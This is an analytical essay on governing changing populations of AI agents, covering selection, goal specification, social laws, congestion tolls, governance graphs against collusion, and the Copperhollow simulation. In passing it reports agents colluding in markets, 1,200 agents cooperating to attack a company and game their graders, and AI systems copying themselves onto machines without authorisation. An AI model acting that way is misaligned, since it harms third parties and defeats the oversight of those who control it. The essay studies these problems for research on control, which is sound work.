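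An agent is "selfish" here if its behaviour helps copies or close relatives of itself to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, one company might instruct its agent never to break the law, and another might tell its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that helps. It will usually perform better, and rivals will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that building some safe agents is not enough, because less scrupulous ones may displace them.

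Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for selection but deny that selfishness follows. They compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, because developers and users choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. Developers also borrow ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems at once, whereas natural selection typically works through small inherited changes. The results of breeding depend on what breeders select for. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* points out that breeders select strongly against dogs that attack people, but have also bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals.

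This reply works only if breeders can see what they are selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour in tests, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures, and expect a trade-off between a system's usefulness and how easily people can control it. If so, breeders who select for usefulness may lose control without intending to.

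The token market counts as breeding because people set the payment rule, and it is a small example of breeding that went wrong. Boudry and Friederich could answer that no customer would keep paying for a calculator that is wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that poor agents should struggle where customers check the work, but note that in some fields customers can't check it or don't bother. Domestication therefore protects the traits that buyers can observe and care about much more than it protects the rest.

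Even fully informed users may make choices that hurt the group. In the public goods game, each user fully controls which agent to copy and sensibly picks the one that earns more, but the users as a group end up poorer. Human control over copying prevents this only if someone chooses on behalf of the whole population.

Selfish agents did not always win in the donor game, but that does not address Hendrycks's main worry, which is how agents will treat people. The game measured whether agents cooperate with one another. The 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July 2026 cooperated well with one another, and many of them used that cooperation to attack a company. Vallinder and Hughes also note that people would not want agents to collude against them.

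Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for agents to copy themselves without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that this is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues respond that AI systems have already exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They do not claim that evolution produced this ability, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

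### What a governing body would have to control

A governing body could change what agents earn, how earnings affect copying, or where new variants come from.

Payoffs are the most obvious choice. The token market could have charged for wrong answers as well as for tokens. Based on the final averages from the two markets, accurate agents would have lost less money than terse ones if each wrong answer had cost more than about 337 units. But the governing body would need to know that accuracy is at risk and be able to check the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already understood how token use and accuracy were linked. Other linked traits may be much harder to anticipate.

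An operator can change the copying rule without knowing every trait that matters. Weaker selection usually preserved more cooperation in the simulated dilemmas, although it would also slow the spread of useful improvements. The operator could also compare groups instead of individuals. In the public goods game, a group of contributors earns two units per member and a group with no contributors earns one, so copying the most successful teams would favour contributors. This works only if teams differ, because when every team has the same mixture, copying a whole team copies its free-riders too.

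An operator could limit the new variants available to selection by replacing bankrupt agents with exact copies, which would remove any bias from rewriting, or by allowing only variants that it has tested. Selection would still act on the agents already present. In the simulated dilemmas, selfish strategies were available from the start, so they could spread without any new variants.

Variants that agents produce themselves would be harder still to control. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection alone with evolution in which agents also pass on what they have learned, and in which they generate and choose their own variants. It finds that each addition speeds up adaptation when learning is effective enough. Faster adaptation does not correct mistaken criteria, however, so such agents may simply reach the behaviour those criteria favour sooner.

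A governing body would also need to know that selection is taking place. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether agents can create new instances, whether prompts or memories persist in them, how these vary, what determines which ones spread, and which outside systems the agents can reach. Developers would have to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, so that an operator could trace a harmful trait to its source and look for it in related agents.

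Müller and colleagues go further and want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". A company that runs all its own agents could come close to this. On an open platform, users decide which agents to keep and outside developers supply new ones, so the company running the platform may control little except what the agents earn there.

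## Can a collective goal be written down in advance?

A governing body has to decide what it wants the population to do before it can reward the right agents. In the token market, the payment rule left out accuracy, and accuracy collapsed. A better rule was easy to write there because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. But several arguments suggest that nobody could adequately describe the goal for a large population with varied tasks before the agents start to interact.

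Writing down a goal in advance can mean forecasting which aim a group will develop, or prescribing an aim and finding rules that produce it. A goal can be impossible to forecast but easy to steer. Nobody can predict which of two equally attractive words 24 agents will adopt, but an operator can determine the outcome by planting enough agents that always use one of them. Conversely, De Marzo and colleagues could predict a group's opinion on renewable energy but could not change it permanently.

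### When the only forecast is a simulation

Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata*, studied how hard it is to forecast a population under a simple central rule. The population consists of identical automata, which are far simpler than language-model agents. Each automaton has a limited number of possible states, and its next state depends only on its present state and a signal, 0 or 1, that all the automata receive. The central rule sets this signal at each step by counting how many automata are in each state. The forecaster knows the rule, the design of the automata and their starting states, and has to work out the state of every automaton after *T* steps.

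The difficulty of forecasting depends on whether the rule singles out a particular state. The rule "Send 1 if more than 100 automata are in the same state" does not, and Buss and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly forecast any population under such a rule, even when *T* is very large. Two automata in the same state receive the same signal and move to the same next state, so groups of automata can merge but never split. Because the signal depends only on the sizes of the groups, it can change only after a merger. With *k* possible states there are fewer than *k* mergers, and once *k* steps pass without one, the population repeats itself forever. Simulating about *k*² steps is therefore enough. In one example, four automata start in four different states. Three of them share a state after three steps, and the population then cycles through the same three arrangements.

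The rule "Send 1 if more than 100 automata are in state A" singles out a state. Buss and colleagues proved that forecasting is PSPACE-complete for rules like this, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They designed automata whose numbers in each state act as a computer's memory, so anyone who could forecast the population could also forecast what the computer would do. There is probably no general forecasting method much faster than running the system step by step.

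A rule's kind is not always obvious. The rule "Every state holds as many automata as state A" mentions A but means only that all states hold the same number. Buss and colleagues proved that no algorithm can classify every rule correctly.

These results look discouraging because almost any useful rule singles out some behaviour. A rule against fraud, for example, has to treat fraud differently from honest trade. Buss and colleagues remark that if a government knew nothing about how its citizens' moods change, it could count on predictable results only from rules that treat all moods alike.

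Choosing good rules is also hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a designer who sets laws for agents that other people will program. A law here is a list of prohibitions, each banning an action in certain situations. It is useful if every agent can still get between any two important states with a plan that works whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The designer has to prohibit enough to stop agents from wrecking one another's plans without leaving them unable to act.

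Finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. In the proof, an agent must complete a series of steps, with a choice of three actions at each. An action works only if the law bans its opposite, so a ban that makes one step possible may rule out the actions needed for another.

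These results concern the worst case. If either the number of automata or the number of states stays below a fixed limit, forecasting is tractable under every rule that Buss and colleagues considered. Finding a useful law also becomes tractable if each agent consists of separate components and only a few laws affect each component. A robot's location, for example, may depend on traffic laws but not on a law about closing windows. Designers can also recognise a good law without a systematic search. They don't need to simulate every journey to see that keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions.

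A governing body may not need a detailed forecast. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, rows of cells that each change according to their neighbours. Some of these systems are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut gives their exact future. But they found simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible ones, including one that can carry out any computation. A collective goal also describes large-scale behaviour, so an observer might predict it without predicting what any one agent will do. However, the patterns that are easy to predict may not be the ones that matter to the governing body.

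Turnover makes the design problem worse. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a slow search for laws may be acceptable because the designer does it only once, before the agents start. They add that this reasoning fails if the designer does not know the makeup of the agents or if that makeup changes over time. When operators replace the models in a population every few months, the designer has to repeat the search, and the old law may be useless before the new one is ready.

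### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

A designer with unlimited computing power would still need the relevant facts. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts needed to plan an economy are never available to a single mind. Many of them concern a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location or quality.

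Hayek also argued that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If nothing unexpected happened, a good plan could stay in force indefinitely. A population with high turnover is far from that situation, because each newcomer may bring information, and perhaps aims, that whoever wrote the plan could not have considered.

Contracts raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, since the parties cannot foresee everything or describe it precisely enough. Instructions to AI agents have the same gaps. An operator who tells an agent to buy the cheapest office chairs has probably not told it to avoid stolen ones. An operator who gives a thousand agents the same instruction has probably also not told them whether they may agree not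 to bid against one another.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A court would not accept that a buyer had ordered stolen chairs just because the order failed to exclude them. This suggests that designers should build agents that can apply such unwritten terms, instead of trying to write complete instructions. Language models have an advantage here because their training text describes many human customs.

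Hayek's own answer was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. They respond to the scarcity without anyone having gathered all the facts.

Neither solution guarantees that the gaps will be filled well. The rules that agents made for themselves on the message board in July 2026 helped them cheat. Mukherjee and Chang (2025) ask in *Agentic AI* how far the norms of self-regulating agent networks would match society's values. Courts usually step in after the damage, which is little help when a thousand agents can exploit the same gap within minutes.

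Prices have a different weakness, which is that they do not reflect harm that nobody pays for. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of a developer whose recommendation system succeeds in keeping people on a social network. The developer learns that the system is also increasing political polarisation and does nothing. Korinek and Balwit call this direct alignment without social alignment, because the system serves its operator's goals but not those of society.

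Hayek's argument is stronger against a detailed plan than against a general criterion. An operator can write "keep the hospitals supplied" without knowing which ship is half empty. But the criterion also has to cover tradeoffs, such as whether to pay more for a reliable supplier, and the right choice may depend on local facts. An operator who fixes the criterion in advance therefore has to leave some discretion to the agents that know those facts.

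### Agents that respond to the rule

A governing body could try to fill the gaps in its knowledge by observing the population. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that such observations can mislead policymakers as soon as they act on them. Economists were using models of the form

*y*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*, *ε*(*t*))

where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* includes government policy, *ε* stands for random shocks, and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed *x* and left *θ* alone. But *θ* reflects how people make decisions, and those decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A change of policy is therefore likely to change *θ* too. A model can forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for choosing another.

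One of Lucas's examples is consumer spending. Suppose that people spend a share *k* of what they regard as their permanent income and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who compares spending with total income will find that each extra dollar of income goes with extra spending of

*k* · Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)]

where Var is the variance of each part of income. If *k* is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the result is 45 cents. If a new policy then removes two thirds of the temporary variance, the result rises to about 68 cents. Anyone who still relied on the old figure would be badly wrong, even though people spend the same share of their permanent income as before.

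Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a related problem. A measure that tracks what a governing body wants tends to stop tracking it once the measure becomes a target. For example, a platform may notice that honest agents receive few complaints and start to rank agents by their number of complaints. An agent can then improve its rank by making it harder to complain, so a low number is no longer good evidence of honesty.

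The usual answer to Lucas is to model how people adapt. An economist who had estimated *k* instead of the 45 cents could have calculated the effect of the new policy correctly. Unlike governments, operators of AI agents can also test a proposed rule on copies of the same agents before adopting it.

A trial like this has to resemble the real population closely. Rewording a prompt can change how strongly agents conform, so adding a new rule to their prompts may change the measurements the operator based it on. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a trial, and the agents of July 2026 tried hard to work out how their graders would judge them.

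Modeling what the agents know and want is also not enough. The population in the token market adapted to a payment rule that none of its agents knew about, so a forecast based on their reasoning would have missed the change.

The speed of change is another difficulty. Lucas expected most adaptation to be slow, which helps explain why forecasters could do well by continually correcting their models. But the agents of July 2026 changed their main project twice within four days. If an operator needs a week to estimate how a population responds to a rule, the estimate may be out of date by the time it is finished.

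### Majorities that contradict themselves

A governing body could ask the members what they think and combine their answers instead of choosing a goal itself. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the combined answers can be inconsistent even if each member's answers are consistent. They start with a court of three judges who must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable.

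The same thing can happen when three AI agents decide whether a supplier should get a bonus. The firm's policy is to pay the bonus if the supplier delivered on time (*p*) and the goods meet the specification (*q*).

| Agent | On time (*p*) | Meets specification (*q*) | Pay the bonus (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

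Each agent applies the policy correctly, but as a group they accept that the supplier met both conditions and still refuse the bonus. The group could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions and applying the policy to the results, which would give the supplier the bonus. It could also vote only on the bonus, in which case the supplier would not get it.

Replacing a single agent can change the decision, and the effect depends on which procedure the group uses.

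| Replacement | Votes for *p* | Votes for *q* | Votes for the bonus | Decision by voting on the conditions | Decision by voting on the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Pay | Refuse |
| A copy of C replaces A | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Pay | Pay |
| A copy of A replaces C | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A copy of B replaces A | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Refuse | Refuse |

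The last replacement is the most troublesome. The new agent opposes the bonus, as the old one did, but for the opposite reason, so a group that votes on the conditions reverses its decision. An operator who had compared only the two agents' final recommendations would have expected no change.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' judgments on that question.

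Inconsistency can also build up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. In a population of AI agents, the voters in September may have taken no part in the earlier votes and may disagree with both.

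A group can restore consistency by giving up one of the requirements. If it votes on the conditions, it gets a coherent set of reasons, but the result can go against the majority's view of the decision itself. With three conditions instead of two, the result can go against every member's view. List and Pettit give a case in which each of three workers opposes giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, although a majority accepts each of the three conditions for doing so. If the group votes on the decision instead, the result follows the majority, but the group may be unable to justify it by what most members believe.

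Another candidate is the requirement that a procedure handle every possible combination of views. List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who answer yes stand on one side of all those who answer no. Agents A, B and C cannot form such a line, because each is alone on one question and would need one of the line's two ends. One B and two copies of C can form one, but if A replaces one of the copies, the original contradiction returns. Whether such a line exists depends on the current members, so a governing body could rely on it only by screening newcomers.

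The bonus policy can still be written down despite these results, because all three agents accept it and disagree only about the facts. The dilemma is more serious if a group has no agreed policy and the governing body wants to derive one from the members' votes, since the votes may not produce a consistent policy.

### A goal that the process creates

A more radical objection is that there may be nothing to write down until the agents have interacted. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment among many agents is a "dynamic and social process" rather than a fixed target. The paper defines alignment as simultaneously fitting the task, basic human values, and the preferences of the particular people the agents represent.

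In one thought experiment, AI agents negotiate over flights, routes and medical supplies after an earthquake. The agents represent a charity, two governments and a logistics company, and all of them want to deliver aid. The charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down and honour its contracts. The goal "deliver aid effectively" does not determine who gets the first plane. What the group pursues will depend on how the agents bargain, and the bargain could change if another government or company joined.

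Carichon and colleagues support the argument mainly with research on people. Human groups tend to trust confident members too much and to suppress disagreement, and responsibility becomes harder to trace when many people share a decision. The paper calls for research and reports no experiments of its own, but experiments with AI agents have since supported parts of its argument. For example, De Marzo and colleagues measured strong conformity among agents.

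The earthquake example shows that a shared objective can leave important questions open, but not that every standard has to come out of the negotiation. If the right goal is whatever the agents agree on, nobody can object when they agree on a plan that leaves one district without medicine. Carichon and colleagues do not accept that conclusion, because their definition of an aligned agent requires it, before any bargaining begins, to protect the well-being of humanity and the plurality of users' values.

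Carichon and colleagues also recommend looking for Pareto-optimal solutions, in which no party can do better without another doing worse. This condition rules out waste but very little else. Sending every plane to one government's citizens could be Pareto-optimal, since any change would leave that government worse off. They therefore want well-defined metrics for choosing among such solutions, which somebody would have to write down.

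The argument is most convincing for goals that ought to change with the membership. If another country suffers damage in the earthquake, the old allocation should not bind its representatives. A governing body could still decide in advance who gets a say and how the parties settle disputes.

### Specifying rules instead of results

Most of these arguments count against specifying an outcome. A governing body can instead specify constraints, which rule out certain actions, or procedures, which determine how the group makes decisions.

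Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out a detailed example with robots on a square grid, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot receives destinations at unpredictable times and must not collide with the others. They designed traffic laws for the robots instead of having one programmer plan every movement, who would have to plan again whenever a robot joined or left.

Their simplest law makes every robot follow the same winding route through the whole grid. The robots cannot collide, and they don't need sensors. But the law is inefficient. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot that has just passed its destination may need almost 10,000 steps to get back to it.

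A more flexible law requires the robots to sense their immediate neighbours. Under this law, the grid has a network of one-way streets, the first robot to reach a junction goes first, and robots follow a stricter routine in the blocks between the streets. Each robot plans its own journeys within these limits. If the grid is large and the robots are few, travelling a distance equal to the grid's width takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid.

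Shoham and Tennenholtz did not need to know the robots' destinations or predict their journeys to prove that there would be no collisions. Any newcomer that obeyed the law could replace a robot that left. The law works less well when the population grows, because the size of the blocks depends on the number of robots.

A designer also has to decide how strict the laws should be. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer ways to reach its own goals. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing a law that imposes as few constraints as possible while still letting the agents achieve their goals. Minimal laws are attractive for a changing population because an agent whose abilities or objectives change has the most freedom to find a new way of working without disturbing the others. However, a law that only just prevents today's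 conflicts may fail when a newcomer can do something the law's designer never considered.

Constraints do not guarantee what the group will achieve. Robots that never collide can still deliver the wrong goods. Limits on individual agents also may not limit the total harm. If each agent may spend up to 100 dollars a day, 1,000 agents can spend 100,000 dollars and 10,000 can spend a million. To keep the total fixed as the population grows, the governing body would have to cap the total itself.

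The traffic laws also work only if the robots obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different designers build the agents, it may be irrational for some agents to follow a given law. A robot that ignored the one-way streets could save time while leaving the others worse off, and the proof that no robots collide would no longer hold.

A governing body gives up even more control over the result if it fixes only the procedure for choosing a goal. Suppose 100 agents may change their goal by majority vote, and 101 newcomers with a different goal join them. The newcomers can replace the original goal without breaking a rule, and the governing body has to accept the change. If it keeps a veto, it needs some view of which outcomes are unacceptable, so it still faces part of the specification problem.

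Ranking some outcomes is easier than describing the whole goal. Korinek and Balwit consider perfect social alignment unattainable, because it would require weighing the welfare of everyone affected. They propose a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves the rest unranked. For example, a governing body might be sure that delivering aid late is better than not delivering it at all, but have no settled view on which of two damaged towns should come first. It could then veto a plan to abandon the delivery, but let the agents choose which town to help first.

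## Can enforced rules hold the goal while the agents change?

A governing body has to enforce its rules on agents that arrive later and behave in ways it did not foresee. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety suggests that this will be hard, because a regulator with only a few responses cannot cancel out many different disturbances. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991), first published in 1958, explains this law from cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems.

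Suppose that 12 kinds of agent may join a population, and that the governing body can ignore an agent, warn it, fine it or suspend it. Suppose also that different kinds of agent always produce different results when given the same response. With four responses for 12 kinds, the governing body has to use at least one response on three or more kinds, so there will be at least three different results however it matches responses to agents. If turnover brings the number of kinds to 24, the minimum rises to six.

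*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Here *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, *E* is the outcomes, *D* is the disturbances and *R* is the regulator's responses. *K* is buffering, which absorbs some of the variety without any active response. For example, if a limit on payments made the 12 kinds of agent behave like four, then four responses could be enough to hold a single outcome.

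Ashby's law assumes that one response leads to different results with different agents, and this is often false. A suspended agent of any kind produces nothing, so suspension alone gives the same outcome for all 12 kinds. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good ways to control a system. Blocking an action is one of those ways, but it also stops agents from doing anything useful with that action. When a governing body wants very different agents to keep working, it again needs either a long list of responses or a formula that generates them.

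### A toll that follows the traffic

*Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) considers a planner who wants to cut traffic delays but does not know how much delay each driver will tolerate. The planner can count the cars on each street but cannot track individual drivers, so the planner sets a price for each street using a formula that depends only on how many drivers are using it. Asking drivers what a trip is worth to them, as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism does, would not be enough, because a driver told to take a roundabout route could ignore the instruction.

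Suppose many agents choose between two routes. Route 1 costs each user *x*, the share of agents on it, and route 2 always costs 1. Without a toll, everyone takes route 1 because it never costs more than route 2, and each agent pays 1. An even split gives the lowest average cost, 0.75, excluding tolls because the planner can return that money. A toll equal to *x* on route 1 produces this split. Route 1 then costs 2*x* in total, so agents leave it whenever 2*x* exceeds 1, and traffic settles at *x* = 0.5.

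In general, if *u* agents on a street each suffer a delay of *c*(*u*), the toll is *u* · *c*′(*u*), the extra delay that one more user causes for everyone else. An agent that switches routes to reduce its combined delay and toll then reduces the group's total delay by the same amount. At *x* = 0.7, an agent that leaves route 1 reduces both by 0.4. Sandholm proved that the efficient split is therefore the only equilibrium and that the agents will reach it from any starting point, even if they know nothing about the group's goal. The proof requires that delays do not level off too sharply as traffic grows, that better options tend to gain users, and that agents keep adjusting until none can do better.

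Now suppose that new agents replace all the old ones, and that each newcomer gains 0.3 from using route 1, perhaps because it passes a supplier. Total cost is now lowest when 0.65 of the traffic takes route 1. The planner does not have to revise the toll rule or even know about the supplier, because newcomers leave route 1 whenever 2*x* − 0.3 is more than 1, which is when *x* is above 0.65. The adjusting toll therefore still minimizes total cost, although the split that does so has changed. If the planner had frozen the toll at 0.5, traffic on route 1 would settle at 0.8.

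Sandholm's drivers differ in whether a trip is worth making, not in which route they prefer. The theorem still covers this example, because a gain of 0.3 for everyone on route 1 is equivalent to an extra cost of 0.3 on route 2. If only some agents are newcomers, the two tolls compare as follows.

| Share of newcomers | Best share on route 1 | With the adjusting toll | With the toll frozen at 0.5 |
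|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

An operator could replace more than half of the population before the frozen toll gave a wrong result, so a long period of success would be poor evidence that the toll suited the newcomers. The frozen toll does only modest damage in this example, though. With only newcomers, the average cost minus the gain is 0.58 at the best split, 0.60 with the frozen toll and 0.70 with no toll.

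Sandholm proved that a planner who has found the efficient split of traffic can fix the tolls at their current level, and that traffic will return to that split after any disturbance in drivers' behaviour. This holds only for the demand the planner set the tolls for, so fixed tolls correct temporary changes in agents' behaviour but may not suit a population with different needs.

Another advantage of the adjusting toll is that an operator cannot avoid it by replacing an AI agent with a fresh copy, because the toll depends on how many agents use a route, not on which agents they are.

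However, the planner has to know how much harm each additional user does. Engineers can measure delay on a street, but measuring how much one more misleading message lowers trust in a market would be much harder. The agents also have to respond to tolls. De Marzo's agents received no payoff and mostly copied the majority, so agents like them might stay on a crowded route however high the toll.

### Warnings, fines and suspensions

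Collusion is hard to penalize one action at a time because it is a pattern across many actions that look harmless on their own. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot prevent collusion through training and written instructions alone. A capable model may treat safety rules as optional when they conflict with its objectives, and agents that behave well separately can drift into collusion when they interact. The paper proposes governing the group through a governance graph, a public list of the states an agent can be in, the permitted moves between them and the evidence that triggers each move.

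Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, built and tested such a graph. An agent starts as Active and can move to Warning, then Fined, then Suspended. Each round, a program called the Oracle compares public market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case if it finds signs of collusion. A second program, the Controller, can then move the agent to a new state, but only along a path set out in the public rules. The Controller records the evidence and the decision in a log that can be added to but not changed.

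Fines start at 35% of an agent's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A suspended agent cannot produce anything for several rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and after two consecutive rounds of better behaviour an agent earns a credit that it can use to reduce a fine.

These sanctions should deter a profit-seeking agent if

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where Δ*π* is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss when it does. If colluding is worth 100 dollars a round and *p* is 0.25, the sanction has to cost at least 400.

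Turnover can upset this balance. An agent that will leave next week loses little from a suspension next month, so *S* is smaller for it. An operator might also erase an agent's warnings by starting a fresh copy under a new name. The toll does not have this weakness, because it applies to any agent that uses the route, whatever its name.

*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond, 2026) describes why governance graphs appeal to regulators of large populations. Checking every pair among 1,000 agents would mean examining 499,500 pairs. With a governance graph, the regulator checks the rules once, however many agents there are, and then monitors each agent. This argument holds when the population grows but not when its composition changes. The sanction has to exceed the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rules, and a more capable newcomer may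 be able to gain more than any agent the designers considered.

### Two firms and two products

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a Cournot market, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sold the same two products. A language model ran each firm. It was told to maximise profit and could see the last 30 rounds and its own notes. The firms could not send each other messages. In an earlier experiment with the same design, such agents had divided the market so that each firm almost monopolised one product.

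In the earlier experiment's market, buyers pay more for a product when only one firm sells it. The price was 100 minus half the number of units sold, and one firm could make the product for 40 per unit while the other needed 50. If the firms compete, they produce about 47 and 27 units, and the price is about 63. If only the lower-cost firm sells the product, it earns the most by making 60 units and charging 70.

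The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and the concentration of each product's market exceeded their levels under competition. They compared a market without rules, one with a ban on collusion written into the prompt, and one with the governance graph. Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of which used the same model for both firms.

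| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Lowest and highest average among the six pairings | 2.8 and 3.6 | 2.4 and 3.6 | 1.5 and 2.1 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and the pairing of two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced collusion in every pairing. It also narrowed the gap between pairings, so the result depended less on which models were in the market. A governing body with a changing population needs this lower dependence on particular models, but the comparison rests on 15 runs per pairing, and no firm's agent was replaced during a run.

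The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so the agents did not simply start to obey. The graph seems to have kept pushing profit-seeking firms away from collusion without giving them a different aim. The researchers did not switch the graph off mid-run, which would have shown whether collusion came back.

The result is also partly circular, because two of the Oracle's four detectors tested for concentration and specialisation, the same two things the collusion grade measured. If both firms had cut their output of both products by the same proportion, prices would have risen but the grade would have been zero. The other two detectors, which tested for firms that moved together or had unusually similar output, might have flagged the cut. The 16% fall in profits suggests that competition did increase, but the fines themselves may account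 for some of the fall.

Firms under the graph also received a notice every round that explained their status, what the Oracle was monitoring and how to recover. Firms under the written ban got the same fixed text each round. A trial with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds, and that a market with two permanent firms leaves out entry and exit. Entry and exit are the main difficulty for a population with high turnover.

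### Replacing every mind in a settlement

If software can reject invalid acts, a governing body does not have to devise an effective punishment for them. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) tests this approach in Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement where five inhabitants draw water and dig, haul and deposit ore. Software checks every attempted act against the true state of the simulated world, then either adds it to a permanent public ledger or rejects it and gives a reason.

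Before the experiments, the researchers chose five properties that should hold whatever the inhabitants were like:

- There is only one accepted history.
- The software refuses every invalid act and gives a reason that a program can read.
- An inhabitant that restarts can recover its duties from the ledger alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

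The original agents were fairly simple programs. Marsden and colleagues impaired them, shut them down mid-task and gave them false information. In 12 further runs, they replaced all five with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. All five invariant properties held in every run.

Almost everything else changed. In a quiet week, the original inhabitants completed 16 to 18 accepted acts, while the language model completed 321 to 429. Inhabitants without the filter on what they remembered collected 54 times as many beliefs and completed only about six acts. When two tasks competed for the same resource, the original inhabitants repeated a refused request about 41 times per run, while the language model stopped after one to three attempts.

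The language model never took over a settlement from the original inhabitants, so the closest thing to turnover was a restart. The model had no memory of its own, so after a shutdown it had only the information the institution provided. In all three runs with a shutdown, it resumed its duties without repeating any accepted work. Copperhollow's inhabitants could recover their duties much as Young's players could follow a convention they knew only from the record of earlier plays.

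Marsden and colleagues distinguish between properties that were tested under pressure and properties that held without being tested. The refusal of invalid acts was tested heavily. In six runs, the researchers told the inhabitants about a batch of ore that had never existed and let them believe it. The inhabitants tried to act on this belief 5,455 times, and the software refused every attempt. The check on false claims was never tested, because none of the language model's 2,581 claims that a duty was complete was false. The check's perfect record is therefore no evidence that it would catch a lie.

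The experiment's most important limit, which Marsden and colleagues acknowledge, is that no capable agent was trying to get round the institution. The inhabitants were confused, forgetful or misinformed, but none had an objective that rewarded finding a gap in the software. The five invariants are therefore robust to changes in the agents' minds, but it is unknown whether they would withstand an agent trying to break them.

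The agents of July 2026 were such opponents. Their campaign against an imagined grader shows that enforcement, or even a mistaken belief in it, can give a group a goal. A governing body that adds a new check may stop one kind of behaviour but also give every agent that dislikes the check a shared goal.

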